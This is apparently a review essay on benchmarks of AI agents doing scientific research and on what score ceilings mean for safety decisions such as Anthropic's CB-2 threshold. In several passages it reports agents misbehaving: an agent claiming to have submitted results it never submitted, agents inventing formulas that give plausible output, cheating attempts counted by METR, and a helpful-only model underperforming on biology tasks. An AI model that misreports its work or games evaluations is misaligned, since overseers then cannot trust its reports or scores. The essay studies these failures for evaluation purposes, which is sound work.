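The agents in *Automating ML for Science* had eight H200 processors for 12 hours and started from a working copy of the best published model. At least one of the four agents improved on that model in each of the 20 benchmarks, but almost always with general machine-learning techniques. Ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average gain, adjusted training settings such as the learning rate in 56% of its runs and changed the network's design in 44%.

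The researchers describe three habits that held the agents back. The agents overrated their own ideas, as when Claude presented a long-established way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. The agents also often left processors idle. Finally, they narrowed their search too early, and might spend the rest of a run refining a change that had helped in the first hour. GPT-5.4 was active for only about one of the 12 hours because it started a long script and waited for it to finish.

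The researchers then wrote instructions to counter each habit. In one set, they told the agent to survey the literature and put bold ideas first. In another, they explained how to keep the processors busy, and in a third, they had it check every hour whether it was merely adjusting settings. With these instructions, Claude's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% and GPT-5.4's from 4.4% to 8.1%.

The evidence is strong for Claude, which improved on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, with a median improvement of about five percentage points. GPT-5.4 improved on only 12, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in four. The researchers had written the instructions mainly for Claude. They also added all three sets of instructions at once, so the rerun does not show which habit had lowered scores the most.

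One benchmark tests predictions of the voltages and power flows in an electricity network. Claude's first run reduced the error by 64.4%, mostly by adding the evaluation measure to the training objective and adjusting the training settings. With the extra instructions, Claude reduced the error by 91.0%. It trained its predictive model mainly to satisfy the circuit's physical laws, then used the prediction as a starting point for solving the power-flow equations. The instructions contained no physics of electricity networks, so Claude evidently had the relevant knowledge already but had not used it in the first run.

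### Working without instructions

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on human guidance. For each of 60 research tasks in 11 fields, it used four prompts with the same data, required output and grader. The table gives the average scores of 18 combinations of model and harness, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol at the two levels of reasoning effort tested.

| What the prompt contains | Average of 18 | GPT-5.6 Sol, lower effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, higher effort |
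|---|---|---|---|
| Full method and procedure | 50.91 | 62.75 | 71.78 |
| General method only | 29.10 | 42.96 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 40.86 | 51.60 |
| Goal, data and irrelevant information | 26.99 | 40.74 | 50.41 |

Removing the procedure lowered the average by 22 points, and removing the general method as well lowered it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing a method.

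Their own example raises a doubt about this. The agent must predict how a pattern will develop on a flat surface. The full prompt gives the governing equation and a complete recipe for solving it. The second prompt describes the kind of equation and suggests types of solver, but does not give the equation. An agent that does worse with the second prompt may therefore have failed to work out the physics rather than the procedure. A prompt with the equation but no recipe would separate these explanations.

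More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score with every prompt, but the gap between full guidance and none stayed at 20 to 22 points. The best models in CompMat-Bench lost almost nothing on single tasks when given less guidance, so the effect of guidance must depend heavily on what the shorter prompt leaves out. Even with full instructions, no combination in ASI-Bench scored above 72.3 out of 100, so agents also lost points in execution, or some tasks or graders are faulty.

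### Correct descriptions and wrong simulations

In *PRBench* (2026), the agents' main weakness was execution. The benchmark has 30 tasks from research groups at Peking University's School of Physics. In each task, the agent reads a paper, writes the simulation it describes and tries to reproduce its numerical results. Several agents understood the methods moderately well, but none fully reproduced a paper's results, and the best overall score was 34%. The strongest system used GPT-5.3, so the scores are out of date, but the errors show how a run can go wrong without any visible failure.

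Some errors were slips, such as a wrong sign in a formula, but others changed the physics. In a nuclear-structure task, an agent replaced the full equations for interacting particles with the textbook equations for a single particle in a fixed field. In a task on the theory of quarks, an agent gave a symbol its usual modern meaning, although the older paper used it for a different quantity. Agents also tended to trust any program that ran without an error message. When they did notice a wrong result, they sometimes simplified the model or made up a formula that gave plausible output instead of looking for the fault.

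The agents may be able to paraphrase physics without understanding it well enough to use it. They may also fail because specialised simulations have few public code examples for a model to learn from, and because a program with a wrong sign can still produce a smooth curve, which makes the error easy to miss. Evaluators could give the agents a test for their program, such as a special case with a known answer. If the agents then found and fixed their errors, they had mainly lacked feedback. If they still could not, a gap in their understanding of physics would be more likely.

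### Unused experiments and wasted budgets

In other benchmarks, the agent has to decide what data to collect. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine models on a standard laboratory problem. The agent heats a plate of unknown material, fits a heat-flow simulator to the measured temperatures, and reports properties such as the plate's conductivity, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. It receives data from one experiment and may design four more. The plate is itself a detailed simulation, so the evaluators know the true values. In some tasks, the agent's simulator lacks part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate.

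In those tasks, the ranges from Claude Fable 5.2 contained the true value 99% of the time and those from GPT-6 Astra 94%, while those from the other seven models did so between 20% and 62% of the time. The two successful models nearly always used all four experiments, and most of the others stopped early. Stopping early may have contributed to the worse results, but the successful models also designed different experiments. In 70% of its runs, Astra heated the plate gently, which makes some of the missing effects negligible. It then usually based its answer on the one dataset that the simulator fitted well. Claude Opus 5.5 heated gently in only 8% of its runs and often combined data that the simulator could not explain. Weston and colleagues did not vary the number of experiments, so the effect of stopping early remains unknown.

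An agent can also collect plenty of data and gain little from it, as happened with the sensor readings in SlowLab. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report something similar in *UNSATZ*, which tests agents on 80 simulated worlds, such as ecosystems, chemical reactions and networks. The agent buys experiments with a limited budget and proposes equations for the world, and a standard program fits the coefficients. A world counts as solved if the equations predict new experiments well, including some under conditions the agent could not have tried. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Spending did not explain the difference, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 90% of their budgets on average, close to Astra's 93%, but each solved little more than a third as many worlds.

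The weaker agents often failed at writing the equations. In one network of twelve nodes, both Astra and DeepSeek identified all 16 connections. Astra used curved functions to describe how the nodes affect each other and solved the world, while DeepSeek used straight-line relations and missed by a wide margin. Agents also relied too much on how well their equations fit their own data. In 235 of the 510 runs with more than one submission, the final equations predicted worse than an earlier version. But only seven of all 720 runs failed because the agent had replaced a version that would have passed.

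*Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* shows that models still struggle with similar work. At least one of the eight models tested beat the expert reference on seven of the 12 tasks, but none did on the other five, which involved estimating uncertainty, inferring hidden quantities or causes, and classifying patients from different scanning sites.

### What a label is worth

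Annotators who read a log know how the run ended, and often what the published solution was. A method that differs from the published one then looks like the mistake, even if it was sensible at the time. Many failed runs also have several causes, such as a weak method, a bug and a time limit, and an annotator who has to pick one may pick the easiest to see. A label also doesn't show how much removing the cause would raise the score, as the reproduction runs in *NatureBench* illustrate.

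The agent's own account in the log can mislead annotators too. At Claude Opus 5.5's highest reasoning setting, 33 of 198 runs in the heating test ended without an answer. In 16 of them, the agent wrote that it had submitted its results, or words to that effect.

Language models can label thousands of runs cheaply, and they are most reliable when the question is narrow. Weston and colleagues asked two models whether an agent's written conclusion named the missing physics. The models were not told which agent had written it, and they agreed on 98% of 1,684 conclusions. They could still have made the same mistakes, and no person checked their answers. But this question can at least be answered from the text. It is often impossible to tell from the text why a run failed, because that depends on what the agent would have done under other conditions.

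Labels are still a good way to find causes worth testing. They would be more convincing if the annotators also labelled successful runs, without knowing which runs had succeeded. If idle processors were as common in successful runs as in failed ones, for example, they would be an unlikely explanation for failure.

### Changing one condition and running again

In a rerun, the evaluators keep the model, tasks and grader the same and change only the suspected cause. The agent's other weaknesses are then present in both runs, so a difference larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the change.

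Weston and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 fails because it is overconfident, doesn't think of a suitable strategy, or doesn't reason for long enough. The results are for tasks in which the simulator lacks physics. The error score is the width of the reported range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, both on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Error score | Ranges that contain the true value |
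|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% |
| Advice to widen the ranges | no clear change | no clear change |
| Astra's strategy, spelled out | 2.5 times better | 4 points higher |
| One level more reasoning effort | 2.9 times better | 76% |
| Two levels more reasoning effort | 28 times better | 97% |

Advising Opus to be more cautious had no effect, so the problem was not simply a reluctance to report wide ranges. With Astra's strategy, Opus's estimates were closer to the truth, but it also narrowed its ranges, so they still often missed the true value. Raising the effort setting by two levels solved most of the problem but used about 13 times as many tokens.

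In the reruns, Opus at its highest effort setting did almost as well as Astra while heating gently in only 18% of its runs. It relied instead on choosing which data to trust. The lack of gentle heating therefore does not explain Opus's failures, even though it was one of the clearest differences between the two in the logs. Part of the remaining gap came from the token limit. When the researchers doubled it for the 33 runs that had ended without an answer, 22 of them produced one, and the share of ranges containing the true value rose from 93% to 99%.

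Changing the harness can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues moved Kimi K2.7 from its maker's harness to Claude Code, and its overall score rose from 19.7 to 27.3. The newer Kimi K3 gained less than a point from the same change. K2.7's low first score was therefore partly due to its harness.

Evaluators can also replace one part of a finished run. For the 490 failed runs in their study, Ji and colleagues replaced each agent's equations with the true ones and fitted the unknown coefficients to the data the agent had collected. The resulting model passed the test in 268 cases (55%). In another 180, it passed only if the fitting started from the true coefficients, which an agent would not know. In the remaining 42, the data were inadequate.

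They also swapped data between agents. In worlds that Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failed agent's data. The failed agents' equations passed in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to Astra's data. The failures in these worlds therefore came mostly from wrong equations.

Even so, better experiments might have helped the agents find the right equations. Data good enough to fit the true equations may fit several wrong ones equally well, and an agent has to tell them apart. One could test this by giving a failing agent Astra's data at the start of a new run and letting it propose equations.

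Leaving out the network worlds, agents solved 71% of the changing systems in which they could measure every quantity, but only 23% of those with hidden quantities. In another rerun, Ji and colleagues gave four agents 18 worlds of the second kind with all the hidden quantities recorded. Successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72, or 24%. The same agents solved 75% of the worlds that had nothing hidden to begin with, so most of the gap must come from something other than missing measurements, perhaps more complicated equations.

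A rerun can still mislead if the change affects more than one thing. The shorter prompt in ASI-Bench's example removed the equation along with the procedure, and more reasoning effort gives an agent more time for every part of the task, including checking its work. A suspected cause may also be real even if removing it alone changes nothing, because another obstacle can still stop the agent. For example, an agent that needs both the right equations and the hidden quantities gains little from seeing the quantities if it cannot write the equations. Guidance and task length interacted in a similar way in CompMat-Bench.

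## What a reported ceiling can mean and how to test it

In the heating test, more reasoning effort removed most of Claude Opus 5.5's failures, so an evaluator who had tried only the lower setting would have greatly underestimated the model. Any score ceiling can mislead in the same way, because the limit may come from the agents, the protocol, the reference or the metric. Evaluators can test for each.

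### Where the limit can lie

If the ceiling comes from the agents, they lack knowledge or skill that no reasonable change of set-up would supply. Evaluators can test which is missing by giving the agent a hint. An agent that makes good use of the hint was missing an idea, while one that still fails probably can't carry the idea out. Evaluators can also run a newer model under the old protocol. If it scores higher, the reference and the metric left room for a higher score. This doesn't prove that the older model had reached its own limit, since the newer one may just handle a poor harness better.

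A limit in the protocol comes from the budget, the harness or the number of rounds, and the test is to change these one at a time and then together. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), a paper on an agent system for drug discovery, supports the general argument that the harness and missing information can hold back a capable model. A larger budget is often the easiest change to try, and McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on some benchmarks kept rising well past the usual number of tokens.

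The expert's reference solution can limit the result in two ways. Some benchmarks cap every score at the expert's level, so an agent that does better gets no extra credit. Evaluators can see this immediately in the raw scores. In other benchmarks the expert solution is weak, so a score near 1 means little. Evaluators can retune that solution, as Lamb did with the published rain scheme, or pay a second specialist to improve it.

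The metric causes the ceiling when noise hides real differences, when some of the error can't be removed, or when some tasks can't be passed even with correct work. Repeated runs measure the noise, and a known solution shows whether a task can be passed. *SMDD-Bench* has 502 tasks in small-molecule drug design, all with a guaranteed solution, so impossible tasks can't explain a low score, although a short time limit still could.

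### An invented result taken through the tests

Suppose agents have 12 hours to build a model that predicts groundwater levels in a simulated aquifer. A simple baseline has an error of 50 centimetres, a hydrologist's solution has 30, and the best agent has 34. The agent's normalised score is (34 − 50) / (30 − 50) = 0.80. Each agent result is an average of ten runs with a standard error of 0.5 centimetres, so two results must differ by about 1.4 centimetres for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

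The evaluators then run the tests in the table. They also fit the coefficients of the hydrologist's model to the training data, which lowers its error from 30 to 27 centimetres. Finally, they calculate the best attainable average error, which is 20 centimetres. Even someone who knew all the simulator's equations could not do better, because the data do not record when farms switch on their pumps.

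| Condition | Error (cm) | Score against the expert | Score against the retuned expert | Score against the best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 34 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Four times the hours | 33.6 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Better harness | 31 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Better harness and four times the hours | 29 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| The same, with a hint | 26 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
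| Newer model, original harness and hours | 28 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

More hours make no clear difference in the old harness, because it discards the agent's notes and the agent spends the added time repeating old experiments. In a harness that keeps the notes, the same increase in hours lowers the error by another two centimetres. An evaluator who only added hours in the old harness might wrongly conclude that the agent had reached its limit.

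The hint is that rain takes several weeks to reach the water table. With the hint, the agent models this delay correctly, so it already had the skill and lacked only the idea. A score with a hint doesn't count as unaided performance, but it matters to anyone whose users could supply the same hint.

Without the hint, the agent's best result is 29. This is better than the hydrologist's original solution but worse than the retuned one, so whether the agent has passed expert level depends on which version the evaluators use. If the benchmark had capped scores at 1, the last three rows would be identical in the expert column.

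The original result was 14 centimetres above the best attainable error. The protocol accounts for five of those centimetres and the missing idea for three, while the other six remain unexplained. They may come from further ideas that the agent lacks. A person might lack them too, since the retuned expert solution is still seven centimetres above the best attainable error. This breakdown depends on the order of the tests, because the hint might have helped less in the old harness.

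The newer model reaches 28 under the original conditions, about as good as the older model's best unaided result. If the evaluators had run only this test, they would have credited the whole improvement to a more capable model and missed what a better harness could do for the older model.

### The DO Challenge, a ceiling that lasted little more than a year

The DO Challenge, a drug-discovery benchmark, has gone through several of these tests. Deep Origin, the company that built it, described it in a 2025 paper and tested newer models on it in 2026. The agent receives a million computer-generated poses, which are ways a molecule might sit in the pocket of a target protein. Each pose has a hidden score for how well it should bind to that protein and avoid three others. The agent may request the scores of up to 100,000 poses, then submits 3,000 it believes are among the best. It may submit three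 times, and its result is the share of the true top 1,000 that it found.

Someone who measured 100,000 randomly chosen poses and submitted the best 3,000 would expect to score about 10%. The 2025 results were as follows.

| Participant | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 teams in an open competition | 10 hours | 16.4% |
| Best run of Deep Thought, the company's agent system | 10 hours | 33.5% |
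| One expert | 10 hours | 33.6% |
| A team that continued after the competition | extended | 37.2% |
| Another expert | none | 77.8% |

Depending on the comparison, the agent's score was double the best human score, equal to it or less than half of it. The competing teams could use AI coding assistants, so even the lowest human score was not a measure of people working without AI. The two expert scores came from different people, so the gap between them may partly reflect differences in skill as well as time.

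The 77.8% result already ruled out the metric as the main limit, because it showed that much better results were attainable. Deep Thought's scores also suggest that the harness mattered. Deep Thought divides the work between several agents, and its best score rose from 11.5% with only a software engineer agent to 32.3% with a reviewer added.

In 2026, Deep Origin first changed only the models. It then kept the models fixed and changed the harness, using the model developers' own command-line tools and a revised Deep Thought with a single engineer agent.

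| Model | Harness | Runs | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original Deep Thought | 3 | 27.3–30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original Deep Thought | 4 | 53.4–92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 2 | 82.1%, 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Revised Deep Thought | 2 | 89.2%, 91.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original Deep Thought | 4 | nothing submitted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 2 | 68.5%, 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised Deep Thought | 2 | 70.7%, 74.8% |

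For Claude, the choice of model made the larger difference. In the same harness, Opus 5 beat the 2025 record in every run, while Opus 4.5 had stayed below it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness determined whether there was a result at all. In the original Deep Thought, the model wrote a lot of code but never completed a pipeline through to submission. One of these programs scored 51.1% when the researchers ran it by hand without changing it. An evaluator who saw only the four failed runs could have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

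In the best run, the newer model took a different approach, searching for the tiny fraction of exceptional poses instead of trying to predict all the scores accurately. In the researchers' comparison, one method had a higher rank correlation with the true scores than the method used in this run (0.542 against 0.506), but found a smaller share of the top poses (0.364 against 0.545). The model also used a submission to find the exact score a pose needed to count as a hit. If an agent has already measured all 3,000 poses it submits, a result of N hits means that the N best of them belong to the true top 1,000. The model worked out the cutoff this way after 46,000 measurements, and could then track its progress by counting hits. Over the run, the share of hits per batch rose from 0.10%, the rate expected by chance, to 2.03%.

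Part of the rise could come from exposure, because the benchmark and example solutions became public in April 2025, before any of the 2026 models came out. Deep Origin gave the models the paper's title and abstract and asked about the study. The models recognised it but couldn't describe how the scoring worked. Opus 4.5 could also have seen the material, and it still scored about 30%. Neither observation rules out that Opus 5 had learned a useful strategy from the material. Each setting also had at most four runs. A new version with another protein and an unpublished scoring rule would separate the effect of exposure from skill.

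The 2025 ceiling was an accurate record of what one system had done, but a poor guide to what agents would do a year later. The new ceiling will be even less informative, because a best score of 92.2% leaves little room for later models to show improvement.

### Why a high score proves more than a low one

An agent that scores well on sound held-out cases has shown the capability by using it, but a low score shows only that this set-up did not elicit it. If s(p) is a model's expected score under protocol p, its capability on the task is the largest s(p) over all protocols that someone could use. Each evaluation measures one s(p), so it can raise the lower bound on capability but can't set an upper bound. Four more failures by GPT-5.6 Sol in the original Deep Thought would have given no information about its chances in Codex.

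This argument depends on the high score being genuine. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted attempts it classified as cheating. According to eWeek (2026), it was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, which is beyond the range METR considers reliable. The higher figure is weak evidence of legitimate ability, but the lower one may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

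A single high score doesn't show reliability either. Opus 5 scored 92.2% and 53.4% in the same harness, so a laboratory that runs it once can't count on getting the higher score. But for misuse, one success may be enough, especially if the user can recognise it.

Failures are still evidence that a model lacks a capability, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the tests were to reveal the capability if it existed. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 30% chance that a model can do something. If their tests would reveal the ability 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 8%. If the tests would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 23%. To support a claim of inability, evaluators therefore mainly need to show that their tests would have found the ability.

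### What a claim of inability needs

Evaluators first have to show that the task can be passed and that the agent attempted it. According to the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol never requested a score for any pose in its failed runs, so those runs tested whether it could get started in that harness rather than whether it could find good molecules. Results from at least two harnesses would have exposed the problem.

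Evaluators should raise the agent's budget until its score stops rising, since otherwise the result is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. They should also test the agent with and without a specialist's guidance and report both results, because a model that needs three sentences of advice to succeed can still do the task for a user who has that advice.

Testing a model on dangerous tasks requires a version that performs as well as it can, so companies train "helpful-only" versions without the usual refusals. But Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

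The number of runs matters too. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Zero successes in a hundred runs is still compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and at a 3% rate, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. These bounds apply only to the tested set-up.

A positive control checks the tests directly. The evaluators apply the same procedure to a model known to have the skill, without telling the testers, and count how often the testers detect the skill. The original Deep Thought would have failed such a check for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no detections in four attempts. The claim also needs a date, because a better harness can overturn it even if the model doesn't change.

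### How ceilings enter safety decisions

AI companies use evidence of inability to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons called CB-2. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model stays below this threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

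Anthropic had described those weaknesses three weeks earlier. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It accepted a user's framing without challenge, and its plans were too optimistic. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of published studies, and gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses.

These judgements came mostly from human testers, because the automated tests no longer set a useful ceiling. On Dyno Therapeutics' RNA design task, for example, Mythos 5.1 matched the top human participants. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but not sufficient" for its decision.

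There is a reasonable case for relying on the testers. They looked for weaknesses in work that resembles the real job, and no score on a two-hour task can measure those. They also tried some of the remedies that have to be tried before concluding that a model can't do something. According to Anthropic, better harnesses and prompts reduced the weaknesses, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". The kind of error also matters. The threshold concerns teams without a specialist, and such a team can retry a step that visibly fails but can't correct a mistake that only a specialist would notice.

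No finite set of tests can prove that a model can't do something, so a company that demanded such proof would have to treat every model as if it had crossed every threshold.

But some of the evidence is limited. Of three chemistry experts, two rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. If the experts judged the advice correctly, the high ratings deserve more weight than the low one, because the third expert may have failed to get good work out of the model.

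Another exercise provides some evidence against the verdict. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. The exercise had only five teams, and because it tested plans only on paper, it doesn't show that a generalist could carry one out.

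The human testers also mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are worse in this version than in the released model, which modestly lowers its confidence. A shortage of ideas can also be partly due to elicitation. In *Automating ML for Science*, for example, general advice on how to work led Claude to use physics it already knew. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers.

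Outside testing of Opus 5.5 only partly fills these gaps. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to study the model's effect on AI research. It did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and its results have little bearing on biology.

The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier wording referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that the current one requires a substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading a model could meet the old description and not the new one, so "below CB-2" doesn't mean quite the same thing under both.

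How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards for that level. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold, but still applied the expanded biological safeguards it had given Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Those safeguards make the decision easier to defend, because the public release doesn't depend entirely on the testers having found the model's limit. The evidence would need to be much stronger if Anthropic cited it as a reason to remove the safeguards.
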